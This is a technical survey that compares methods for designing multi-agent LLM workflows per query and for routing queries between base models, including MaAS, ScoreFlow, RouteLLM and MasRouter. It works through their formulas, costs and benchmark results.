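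| GSM8K | 87.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 46.3 | 47.9 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| MultiArith | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | – |
| HumanEval | 87.1 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Average | 77.5 | 78.9 | 82.3 | 83.6 | – |

MaAS scored an average of 1.3 points higher than the rerun of AFlow, and its lead on MATH and HumanEval was two or three problems. The original AFlow scores are higher than those of MaAS on all four benchmarks they share, although the plain call also scored higher on GSM8K and MATH in the original AFlow experiments. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence for choosing a workflow per query.

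The savings are larger. On MATH, MaAS cost $3.38 to train and $0.42 to run on the test set, compared with $22.50 and $1.66 for AFlow. However, the MaAS costs don't match its token counts. The costs of the other five methods in the comparison all fit prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, MaAS would have cost $1.89 to train and $0.71 to run, making its running cost 43% of AFlow's instead of 25%.

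Removing parts of MaAS gives a better idea of what per-query design contributes. Without early exit, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on MATH and 1.4 on HumanEval, while the cost per query rose by 21% and 65%. Without the LLM's changes to the operators, accuracy on MATH fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, 0.3 points above self-consistency. So most of the accuracy gain on MATH seems to come from better operators, which a fixed workflow could also use, while early exit mainly saves money.

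The results on GAIA support MaAS more strongly because GAIA's questions are more varied. MaAS scored 20.7%, compared with 16.6% for the next-best system, TapeAgent, and 8.0% for AFlow. The lead over TapeAgent is 4.1 points, or about 15 of 372 questions, with a standard error of about 2.9 points if the two results are independent. MaAS may lead AFlow partly because it can search the web through ReAct, while AFlow's usual operators don't include web search.

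### Training a model to write the workflow

MaAS can only combine operators from its list, though it can revise those operators. A language model that writes the workflow as code has more freedom, and several groups have trained models to do this. The groups differ in what they count as a good workflow during training.

| Method | Model trained to write workflows | Training examples | What training favours |
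|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-GPT | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11,442 queries, each paired with a workflow | Imitating workflows that worked on similar queries |
| ScoreFlow | Llama 3.1 8B | Pairs of workflows for the same query | The workflow that scored higher |
| FlowReasoner | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B or 14B | About 1,400 examples from DeepSeek R1, then its own attempts | Passing tests, with further terms for the code's complexity and diversity |

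In *MAS-GPT*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) began with more than 40 workflows written as Python functions. They ran each one on training queries about mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B as the base model. They then grouped similar queries and assigned each group the workflow that solved the most of its queries. Another LLM adapted the workflow to each query, for example by removing a biology expert from the workflow for a physics question, and briefly explained why it was suitable. They kept the adapted version only if it scored at least as well as the original.

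Ye and colleagues got the best results from training data in which similar queries shared a starting workflow. When they instead paired each query with a random workflow that had solved it, accuracy on MATH fell from 68.7% to 60.3%. Many workflows solve an easy query, so one success is weak evidence of which workflow suits it.

With Llama 3 70B running the workflows, MAS-GPT averaged 65.5 over eight benchmarks, 3.9 points above self-consistency. About half of that lead came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. On five benchmarks, the lead over the next-best method was 1.2 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.1 with Qwen2.5 72B. MAS-GPT also raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview by 13.3 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that is only four more correct answers out of 30.

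*ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on comparisons between workflows rather than on examples to copy. The model writes eight workflows for each training problem, and GPT-4o-mini runs them. Every two workflows with different scores form a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train on such pairs, makes the better workflow in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. DPO does not account for the size of the difference between the two scores, and scores from a few runs are noisy.

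Score-DPO, ScoreFlow's version, uses the size of the difference. It draws each pair with a probability proportional to (s_w − s_l)³, where s_w and s_l are the scores of the better and worse workflows, and minimises

−log σ( s_w r_w − (1 − s_l) r_l )

Here r measures how much more likely the model has become to write a workflow, compared with a reference version of the model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On mathematics and code, each score is the average of three runs. A pair with scores of 1 and 0 is drawn 27 times as often as a pair with scores of 2/3 and 1/3, and each of its r terms has a weight of 1, compared with 2/3 for the other pair.

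ScoreFlow averaged 85.3 over six benchmarks, compared with 80.6 for AFlow and 77.3 for self-consistency. Its lead over AFlow was therefore 4.7 points; the 8.2% improvement in the abstract is close to its lead over the average of all eight competing methods. Ordinary DPO averaged 83.2, and training only on the better workflows averaged 81.1, about the same as AFlow, so preference training accounts for most of ScoreFlow's lead over AFlow. As in the MaAS comparison, AFlow had only GPT-4o-mini as its optimiser model.

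In *FlowReasoner*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model on workflows and reasoning from DeepSeek R1, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes a workflow, gets feedback from tests of the resulting program, and tries again for up to ten rounds. The reward combines the share of tests passed with measures of the code's complexity and diversity.

FlowReasoner scored 81.9% across three programming benchmarks, 10.5 points above a plain call to o1-mini and 5.1 above MaAS. But FlowReasoner's workflows ran on o1-mini, while Gao and colleagues took the settings for MaAS and AFlow from the MaAS paper, which used GPT-4o-mini. When they ran FlowReasoner's workflows on GPT-4o-mini, it scored below MaAS on all three benchmarks and within 0.4 points of AFlow. The stronger base model probably explains most of the lead over MaAS. Reinforcement learning added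 1.6 points to the 7B model and 0.4 to the 14B model.

FlowReasoner also needs test cases for each new query, so Gao and colleagues limited it to programming. In their formal description, it picks the workflow that does best against the query's correct answer. If the tests that guide the ten rounds also score the final program, the result overstates what the method could do on a problem with no known answer.

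### Orchestrators that decide during the run

MaAS, MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow all choose a workflow before any intermediate results are available. An orchestrator is a model that chooses the next step as the work proceeds. For example, to find out which of two companies hired more people last year, it could assign one agent to each annual report and, if one report lacks the figure, create a third agent to search the news.

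In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can act on the task directly, delegate a subtask, or finish. To delegate, it creates a new agent by specifying an instruction, the context to pass on, a set of tools and a base model. These choices cover most of what an engineer would otherwise fix in advance. The training objective subtracts a weighted cost, as in MaAS, so the orchestrator can learn when a subtask is worth delegating and when a cheaper model is good enough.

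*E³-Orch* (2026) adds a planning step. Its orchestrator proposes a milestone, draws up a graph of the subtasks that lead to it, delegates them, and revises the plan when the results come back. Reinforcement learning trains only the orchestrator, while the models that carry out the subtasks stay fixed. The training procedure judges a decision by branching at that point and comparing the outcomes of different choices. The reward covers task performance, cost, and whether the plans are complete enough to run.

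The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI has trained an orchestrator on a much larger scale. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2.5 describes an orchestrator that creates up to 100 subagents and coordinates up to 1,500 steps. Its successor, K2.6, extends these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The reward for K2.5 has the form

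r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The orchestrator is rewarded for performing well on the task, for working in parallel and for finishing. Training gradually changes the weights of the last two rewards. They probably help because a model that never delegates can't discover when delegation is useful. However, rewarding parallel work could also teach the orchestrator to create agents that contribute nothing. Moonshot uses a measure called Critical Steps to distinguish real parallel progress from this kind of unnecessary work. It has not published the full algorithm, so other groups can't easily reproduce the training or check how well it works.

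*SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models can act as orchestrators. It defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator creates agents during the run, each with its own role, base model, tools and context, and the agents can work in parallel. A model may direct such a team well even if the team does no better than one agent with the same budget.

### Does each query need its own workflow?

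*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* challenges query-level design most directly. Wang and colleagues, a different group from ScoreFlow's, reran AFlow and ScoreFlow with Qwen-Plus as the base model and Qwen3 8B as AFlow's optimiser model. They also measured coverage, the share of test queries that at least one of several attempts solves. The table gives coverage for five runs of AFlow's best workflow and for its five best workflows together.

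| Benchmark | AFlow's best workflow | ScoreFlow | Coverage, best workflow run five times | Coverage, five best workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.3 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 93.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 87.0 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the five workflows together solve more queries than ScoreFlow, if a query counts as solved when any of the five answers is right. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small pool of reusable workflows can provide most of the benefit of query-level design. But ScoreFlow gets only one attempt at each query. A real system using the pool would have to choose among the five answers, so these results are an upper limit on what the pool could achieve.

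Comparing single attempts is fairer, and it also supports the sceptics' view. Across the six benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested, ScoreFlow beat AFlow's best workflow by an average of only 0.4 points, compared with 4.7 in ScoreFlow's own experiments. AFlow was ahead on three of the six. The stronger base model may explain some of the difference between the two averages.

Wang and colleagues also argue that much of ScoreFlow's advantage could come from randomness, because repeating one workflow sometimes solves extra queries. Their results on MATH give this little support. Running the best workflow five times raised coverage by only 0.5 points over a single run, while running five different workflows raised it by 4.1 points. The workflows apparently succeed on different problems, so choosing well between them could help.

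### What SCALE saves

The same paper introduces SCALE, a cheaper way to search for a single task-level workflow. It starts with a few ordinary rounds of AFlow. After that, the optimiser model predicts each new workflow's score from its code and from the results of earlier workflows, and SCALE runs the workflow on only 1% to 3% of the validation problems. It combines the two scores as

Ŝ = (1 − α) S_pred + α S_few

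where S_pred is the prediction and S_few is the score on the small sample. If the two are within a tolerance τ of each other, α is zero. Otherwise, α is the gap divided by τ and multiplied by the share of validation problems in the sample, up to a fixed maximum. In an invented case with a prediction of 0.80, a sample score of 0.60, τ = 0.01 and a 2% sample, α is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 and the combined score is 0.72.

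SCALE used 54% to 83% fewer tokens than AFlow's search for a single workflow and scored 0.6 points lower on average. The often-quoted 83% is the reduction on MBPP, the benchmark where it was largest, and doesn't measure the effect of replacing query-level workflows with a pool. Against ScoreFlow, SCALE used about 76% fewer tokens in total and scored 1.1 points lower. These counts include ScoreFlow's training and the writing of its test workflows, but exclude the tokens either method used to run the finished workflows.

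The predictions were poor at ranking workflows. Their correlation with the true scores was 0.05, compared with 0.68 for the small samples and 0.52 for the combination. A sample can be a single problem, which is 3% of HumanEval's 33 validation problems. SCALE's good results may be due less to its predictions than to the similarity of AFlow's candidates. Wang and colleagues found that the five best workflows had nearly the same test scores, so picking the wrong one of these barely lowers the score.

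### Evidence from more varied queries

*MoFlow* (2026) tests task-level design more directly. It searches for workflows that offer different trade-offs between accuracy, cost and other goals. The task-level version runs one search for each benchmark. The query-level version runs a small search for each query and scores candidates using paraphrases of the query and repeated runs. Across six benchmarks, the task-level version matched or beat the query-level version on nearly every goal. The query-level searches were cheaper to run, but their workflows used up to 11.6 times as many tokens per problem as the task-level workflows.

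Those query-level workflows also overfitted their own test runs. On fresh versions of the same query, their combined quality score fell to as little as 28% of its original value, while task-level workflows kept at least 66%. A search based on only one query has little to generalise from. Trained generators such as ScoreFlow learn from many queries, so they may not have this weakness.

The best evidence for query-level design comes from mixed collections of queries. ScoreFlow's developers reported that its lead over AFlow was larger on a task combining GSM8K, MBPP and DROP than on any of the three separately. Ye and colleagues found that a workflow AFlow had optimised on MATH did worse than a single call on benchmarks outside mathematics, while MAS-GPT did better than both. *HierFlow* (2026) likewise argues that task-level methods often fail outside the domain they were trained on.

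In these comparisons, AFlow has to use one workflow for very different kinds of work. An engineer could instead run AFlow once for each kind, then send mathematics questions to one workflow and programming questions to another. The results show that one workflow isn't enough for a broad service, but a few might be.

Two later methods take this middle course. Preliminary tests for *FlowBank* showed that the AFlow candidates with the best individual scores may not make the best pool, because they can all fail on the same queries. A weaker workflow can add more to the pool if it solves different queries. The tests also showed that combining fixed workflows with ones written for individual queries could improve the balance between accuracy and cost, so a pool need not replace query-level design entirely.

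*RA-MoWE* (2026) groups queries by which workflows solve them, instead of by subject. It runs a fixed set of reference workflows on the training queries and records how well each does. A query that only a workflow with a test step can solve gets a different record from one that any workflow can solve. RA-MoWE uses these records to write a few expert workflows. With GPT-4o-mini, six clusters of training queries showed clearly different patterns of success, which is evidence that different workflows suit different queries. Running all the reference workflows on every new query would cost too much, so RA-MoWE trains a model to predict the record from the query's text.

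## How does a router choose one base model for one query?

RA-MoWE predicts from a query's text which workflows will solve it. A router makes a similar prediction about base models. It reads a query, picks a model from a fixed pool and returns that model's answer. MasRouter extends routing to teams of agents, but most routing research concerns single calls.

### Why one model isn't the best choice for every query

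Routing can help because models fail on different queries and their prices differ widely. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 large models on ten benchmarks. GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35% of the software-engineering problems, compared with 17% for GPT-5. Qwen3-235B did better than GPT-5 on short factual questions (54% against 48%) and cost $7 to run on the whole test set, compared with $126 for GPT-5.

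The best single model is the one with the highest average accuracy across all queries. A perfect router, usually called an oracle, has advance information about which models will answer each query correctly and picks the cheapest of them. The difference between the two is the most that routing could add to accuracy.

In the invented example below, three models answer ten queries, and a learned router makes some plausible mistakes.

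| Query | Model A (1 cent) | Model B (3 cents) | Model C (10 cents) | Perfect router | Learned router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | A, right | A, right |
| 2 | right | right | right | A, right | A, right |
| 3 | right | right | right | A, right | A, right |
| 4 | right | right | right | A, right | B, right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | B, right | B, right |
| 6 | wrong | right | right | B, right | A, wrong |
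| 7 | wrong | wrong | right | C, right | C, right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | right | C, right | C, right |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | A, right | C, wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | A, wrong | C, wrong |
| Correct answers | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Total cost (cents) | 10 | 30 | 100 | 32 | 50 |

Model C is the best single model, with 80% accuracy. The perfect router reaches 90%, a gap of 10 percentage points, at about a third of C's cost. The learned router sends query 4 to a more expensive model than it needs and query 6 to a model too weak to solve it. It also wastes 20 cents by sending queries 9 and 10 to C, which can't solve them. Overall, the learned router gets one fewer answer right than C, at half the cost.

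Comparing the learned router with a random choice between two models tests whether its predictions help. Randomly sending two-sevenths of the queries to C and the rest to B would also cost 50 cents and get 6.6 answers right on average. The learned router gets 7, so its predictions add about 0.4 correct answers per ten queries.

### How routers make the choice

Many routers estimate each model's chance of answering the query correctly, p, and its cost, c. They then pick the model with the highest value of

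p − λc

As in the objective for workflows, λ is the weight on cost.

A nearest-neighbour (kNN) router estimates each model's chance of success from how often that model succeeded on the most similar past queries. It finds these queries by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text. If A solved 12 of the 20 nearest queries and C solved 18, their estimates are 0.6 and 0.9.

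A cascade looks at an answer before deciding whether to pay for a better model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, call models in a set order and return the first answer that satisfies

score(query, answer) ≥ threshold

If no earlier answer passes, the router returns the last model's answer. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the scorer is a small trained language model, and an optimiser chooses the order of the models and the threshold at each stage.

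With a perfect scorer, a cascade from A to B to C would get nine of the ten queries in the table right. All ten go to A, five continue to B and three to C, for a total of 10 + 15 + 30 = 55 cents. This is more than the perfect router's 32 cents because the failed attempts add to the cascade's cost. A real scorer would do worse, since it sometimes accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Chen and colleagues reported that FrugalGPT could match the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4 by 4% at the same cost, but those figures are for 2023 models and prices.

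*RouteLLM* (2024) chooses between a strong model and a weak one before either has answered. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes its training data as 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. From these, RouteLLM learns to predict how likely the strong model's answer is to win, and uses the strong model if

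P(strong model wins | query) ≥ threshold

Raising the threshold sends fewer queries to the strong model and saves money. RouteLLM has four versions of the predictor, from a ranking based on similar past queries to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. All of them learn from preferences, which can differ from correctness. People may prefer the strong model's answer for its style when both answers are right, and sending the query to the strong model would then cost more without improving accuracy.

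*RouterDC* (2024) can choose among many models. It learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each model and picks the model whose vector is closest in direction to the query's. Training moves a query's vector towards those of models that answered it well and away from those of models that did badly. A further training step keeps the vectors of similar queries close together. The basic selection rule does not account for cost.

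*GraphRouter* (2024) represents tasks, queries and models as nodes in a graph. A link between a query and a model records the model's performance and cost on that query. For a new query, a neural network scores the possible link to each model, and the router picks the model with the highest score. *GraphRouter* reports a lead of at least 12.3% over the methods it was compared with.

### Learned routers against the best single model

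Li and colleagues retrained these routers on 70% of their benchmark queries and tested them on the rest. FrugalGPT and RouteLLM chose between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, while GraphRouter and Avengers-Pro could choose among all 13 models. Avengers-Pro groups the training queries into 64 clusters by similarity. It then picks a model for each new query based on the models' records on similar queries and their cost, which has an adjustable weight.

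The table gives each method's average accuracy with and without ArenaHard, a benchmark on which an LLM judges the answers, because some ArenaHard scores look wrong. The cheapest version of GraphRouter cost almost exactly as much as Qwen3-235B and had nearly the same scores on most of the other benchmarks, which suggests that it sent almost every query to that model. Yet it scored 85% on ArenaHard, while Qwen3-235B scored 74%.

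| Method | Average of ten benchmarks | Average without ArenaHard | Cost of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7 | 53.7 | $7 |
| GPT-5 alone (best single model) | 66.0 | 65.5 | $126 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7 | 56.9 | $59 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | 66.2 | $111 |
| GraphRouter, most accurate version | 67.8 | 65.7 | $150 |
| Avengers-Pro, near its most accurate setting | 68.6 | 67.8 | $124 |
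| Perfect router | 85.7 | 84.1 | $23 |

FrugalGPT did slightly worse than a random choice between its two models. Sending 44% of the queries to GPT-5 at random would also cost $59 and average 60.2%. Li and colleagues used a default threshold of 0.5 and a cascade of only two models, so a more carefully tuned version might do better.

On most benchmarks, RouteLLM's costs and scores were almost identical to GPT-5's. The main exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where RouteLLM sent most queries to the cheaper Qwen3-235B. Accuracy there rose from 48% to 55%, which accounts for all of RouteLLM's small lead over GPT-5 outside ArenaHard and nearly all of its savings. An engineer could get most of this benefit by sending short factual questions to Qwen3-235B.

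Avengers-Pro is the strongest evidence for learned routing in these results. It beat GPT-5 by more than two points at about the same cost, and another setting matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. But a fixed rule that used the best model for each benchmark would have averaged 69.2%. Avengers-Pro may therefore have learned mainly to recognise the type of question, which is easier when the training and test queries come from the same benchmarks.

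The results were similar for a pool of 20 small models with seven to nine billion parameters. The best single model averaged 68.0% over 15 benchmarks. GraphRouter reached 70.3% and the original Avengers, which also uses clusters, reached 71.9%, but RouterDC reached only 61.3%. The perfect router scored 91.6%, which is 23.6 points above the best single model, and the best learned router closed only about a sixth of that gap.

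Complex routers have little or no advantage over k-nearest neighbours (kNN). Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. Averaged over the five, kNN scored 76.95%, only 0.06 points below the best router, and RouterDC scored 73.8%. The top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and none of the differences the researchers could test was statistically significant. The best router was still 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router.

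### Why most of the gap remains

The gap overstates what a router could achieve, because a perfect router also benefits from lucky guesses. Suppose two models guess independently on true-or-false questions. Each is right half the time, but at least one is right 75% of the time, so a perfect router scores 75%. No real router can beat 50%, because nothing in a question reveals which guess will be right.

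Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, measured how much real routers recover of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router. With eight small models on four benchmarks, the gap was 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router that saw only the question gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap. Confidence intervals that allow for picking the best of several routers after seeing the results included zero on all four benchmarks, so the tests did not establish that any of those routers beat the best single model.

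But luck doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model on one benchmark and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were right. About 93% of the gap remained. This test removes guesses that vary between samples, but not wrong reasoning that consistently gives the right answer.

Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are good on average. Queries that few of the models could solve made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. On these queries, routers kept choosing the models with the best overall records, even though the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. Different routers often picked different models, but when two routers were compared, each succeeded on roughly as many queries that the other failed.

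Lu and colleagues trained eight routers on 13 times as many queries, using a larger embedding model fine-tuned for routing, but average accuracy rose by only 1.24 points. A kNN router with the same data and embedding model, but no fine-tuning, matched the eight routers' average of 69.4%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need part of a model's answer as input, because some difficulties only become apparent once a model attempts the problem. Cascades already use models' answers, although FrugalGPT's results show that scoring an answer is difficult too.

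The type of task may provide much of the information useful for choosing a model. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 recent models twice on 294 questions, covering seven types of task in three languages, and counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly both times. The best single model failed on 29 questions that another model solved. Choosing one model for each type of task solved 21 of the 29, and choosing separately for each language solved two more.

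Lee then set up a fixed table that assigns one model to each combination of task and language. Routing with this table got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. These figures are optimistic because Lee chose the models and scored them on the same questions, with only 14 questions per combination. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the table may partly reflect differences between benchmarks. Even so, a learned router needs to beat a table like this one, not just the best single model.

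### Routers in commercial products

OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 that sends users' queries to different OpenAI models. Microsoft offers Model Router on its Azure cloud service, and OpenRouter and Not Diamond sell routing across models from several companies. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router uses a small language model to sort each query into a category, then picks the model with the highest score for that category.

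*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 routers, including several of these products, on 8,400 queries. Each router used its own pool of models, so the results compare whole systems rather than decision rules. On the initial leaderboard, which combined accuracy and cost with measures such as speed, Azure's router ranked first and Not Diamond's last. GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty but cost much more than most of the others. vLLM's router and an academic one called CARROT cost about 35% less than the best model in their own pools and lost less than 2% of its accuracy.

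Most of the other routers relied too heavily on their strongest model. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes one cause, known as routing collapse. When several models have nearly equal predicted scores, a small error can change which one ranks first. As the budget grows, these errors increasingly lead the router to choose the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would be good enough.

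A newer test gives less reason to use a commercial router. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six routers in 14 settings with a random choice between two strong current models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. None beat the random choice on 800 queries. vLLM's router came closest, 1.0 ± 1.8 points behind, but it had learned from examples that the researchers supplied. Azure's router trailed by 2.2 or 8.4 points depending on its setting, OpenRouter's by 2.0 to 8.8, and Orca's by 10.5.

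Part of the deficit could come from a poor choice of models for the pool. To check this, Wang and colleagues also compared each router with a random choice among only the models that router could use, and no router beat the random choice.

They also found that the difficulty of a query had little or no effect on how strong a model the routers chose, and a simple model of difficulty helps explain why. If two models have abilities θ₁ and θ₂ and a query has difficulty d, the stronger model's advantage is

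σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

where σ turns any number into a probability. With abilities of 2 and 0, the advantage is 0.46 on a query of difficulty 1 but only 0.04 on one of difficulty 5, which both models will probably get wrong. Paying for the stronger model therefore helps most on moderately hard queries. In Wang and colleagues' data, using it for the second-hardest fifth of queries gave 6.3 points higher accuracy than using it for the hardest fifth.

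Wang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in how researchers usually evaluate routers, since users may want the stronger model for their hardest questions. They built a two-model router that sends harder queries to the stronger model, but it also failed to beat the random choice. They conclude that a well-chosen pair of models leaves little for a router to improve.

### Unfamiliar queries and new models

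Routers that rely on embeddings do worse on unseen types of query. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that kNN lost 2.63 points when the queries changed, while more complex routers lost 6.67. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues trace the problem to the embeddings, because two questions can be about similar subjects but need different models. They got better results on unseen tasks by replacing the embedding with the internal state of a small language model as it processes the query.

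A router has no record of how well a new model performs. A kNN router can add a model without retraining, but someone first has to run the model on the stored queries. In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) reduce this work by describing each model by its results on a set of representative prompts, so a new model only has to answer those prompts before the router can use it. They tested the method on more than 30 models that the router had not seen in training.

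*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) uses a written description of each model instead. In one test, researchers replaced the three models it chose most often, including GPT-5. Without retraining, the router sent 98% of queries to the replacements, but its score fell from 59.3% to 54.0%. Retraining it on the new pool raised the score to about 60.6%, so the router could use new models from their descriptions alone but used them better after retraining.

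Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, train one router, RouteFM, on many model pools and query types. Instead of a model's name, RouteFM receives a few past queries with the quality and cost of the model's answers, and uses them to predict how the model will do on a new query. On a benchmark of questions with images, which Lai and Ye had left out of the training data, RouteFM beat the strongest competing method by 2.23 points with only eight past results per model.

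## How does MasRouter choose structure, roles and models together?

A router for single calls makes one decision per query. In a team of agents, the best choice of base model also depends on how many agents there are, what each one does and whose output it reads. MasRouter (Yue et al., 2025) makes all these choices for each query, using lists that people write in advance.

The three lists contain base models, roles and collaboration modes. A collaboration mode is a ready-made structure, such as a debate, or a chain in which each agent reads the previous agent's output. For each query, the router picks a mode, a number of agents, a role for each agent and the base models that run them. As in MaAS, the aim is to maximise E[ R − λC ], the average score minus the weighted cost.

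### Mode, team size, roles and models

MasRouter starts with the mode. A text encoder turns the query into an embedding, and a small network uses this to set the mean and spread of a normal distribution. MasRouter draws a vector H from the distribution, which serves as a compressed description of the query, and compares it with a vector H_T for each mode T:

P(T) ∝ exp( H · H_T / τ )

The dot product H · H_T is larger when the mode fits the query better, and τ (tau) controls how strongly the best match dominates. Yue and colleagues set τ to 1, so if the dot products for a chain and a debate are 2 and 1, the chain is about 2.7 times as likely as the debate. This formula comes from the final version of the paper, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. The preprint used the query's embedding in place of H, but the main results are the same in both versions.

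The vector H also determines the number of agents, k. A learned function δ (delta) converts it into an estimate of difficulty between 0 and 1, and

k = ⌈ δ(H) · γ ⌉

where γ (gamma) is the maximum number of agents and the brackets mean rounding up.

Next, MasRouter draws the roles one at a time. The probability of each role depends on the query, the mode and the roles already in the team, so drawing a programmer can make a tester more likely to come next.

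The last step assigns the base models. MasRouter computes a probability p for each model from the query, the mode and the roles taken together. The chance that n₁ agents use the first model, n₂ the second and so on follows a multinomial distribution:

P(n₁, n₂, …) = k! / (n₁! n₂! …) × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

The fraction counts the different ways to hand out the models among the agents.

### One query worked through

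Suppose a user asks for a function that sums the odd elements in even positions of a list. MasRouter estimates the query's difficulty at 0.4 and can use at most six agents. The probabilities below are invented.

| Choice | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Chain | 0.5 |
| Number of agents | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, rounded up to 3 | Fixed by H |
| Roles | Algorithm designer, programmer, test analyst | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
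| Base models | Two agents on GPT-4o-mini, one on Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441 |

Given H, the probability of drawing this team is 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.441, or about 2.6%. All three agents use GPT-4o-mini with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so most teams mix models even though each agent has a 70% chance of using GPT-4o-mini.

The two-to-one split covers three arrangements, each with probability 0.147, because any of the three agents could be the one on Claude. Yue and colleagues motivate the method by matching models to roles, such as giving a mathematics analyst a model trained on mathematics. But their formula gives every agent in the team the same model probabilities, so the roles affect which models the team uses but not which agent gets which model.

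### Training on the result and the cost

MasRouter trains with policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. It draws a team, runs it, and computes the reward R − λC. It then adjusts the networks in proportion to

(R − λC) × ∇ log P(team)

The probability of the team is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of terms for the mode, roles and models. Suppose λ is 15, C is in dollars and running the team in the example costs $0.002. If the team answers correctly, the reward is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 and all of these choices become more likely. If it answers incorrectly, the reward is −0.03 and they become slightly less likely. As in GPTSwarm, every choice in a run gets the same credit. MasRouter draws five or ten teams per training query.

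Rounding makes the number of agents hard to train, because a small change in the difficulty estimate usually leaves the number unchanged. Yue and colleagues therefore use the unrounded value in training and replace the factorials with the gamma function, which extends them to fractions. The approximation is rough, and in the example the factor of 3 for a two-to-one split becomes Γ(3.4)/(Γ(3)Γ(2)), or about 1.5.

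### The 2025 results

The model pool contained GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. MasRouter could choose from 26 roles and six modes: chain of thought, Reflexion, self-consistency, debate, a chain and a complete graph. Some programming roles run code on tests, and one of the roles for general questions looks up facts on Wikipedia.

MasRouter averaged 85.93 over five benchmarks. AFlow with GPT-4o-mini averaged 84.20, and RouterDC averaged 82.42. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best single model, averaged 80.54 with a plain call. The table compares MasRouter with the best result on each benchmark from any method that used one base model throughout.

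| Benchmark | Best plain call | Best method with one base model | MasRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.04 (Gemini) | 83.22 (GPTSwarm, Gemini) | 84.25 |
| GSM8K | 93.17 (GPT-4o-mini) | 94.91 (AFlow, Gemini) | 95.45 |
| MATH | 74.39 (Gemini) | 75.31 (self-consistency, Gemini) | 75.42 |
| HumanEval | 86.33 (Claude) | 90.06 (AFlow, GPT-4o-mini) | 90.62 |
| MBPP | 73.40 (Claude) | 82.20 (AFlow, GPT-4o-mini) | 84.00 |

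MasRouter is ahead on every benchmark, but its average lead over the middle column is only 0.8 points. This comparison favors the older methods, since the best of them is chosen after the results are known. On MATH, a vote among several answers from Gemini did almost as well as MasRouter, and on HumanEval the lead over AFlow is less than one problem.

The two programming benchmarks account for two-thirds of MasRouter's lead over the best plain calls. Half of its 3.5-point lead over RouterDC comes from MBPP. A single-call router can't run code on tests, so much of this advantage may come from the roles rather than from choosing models well.

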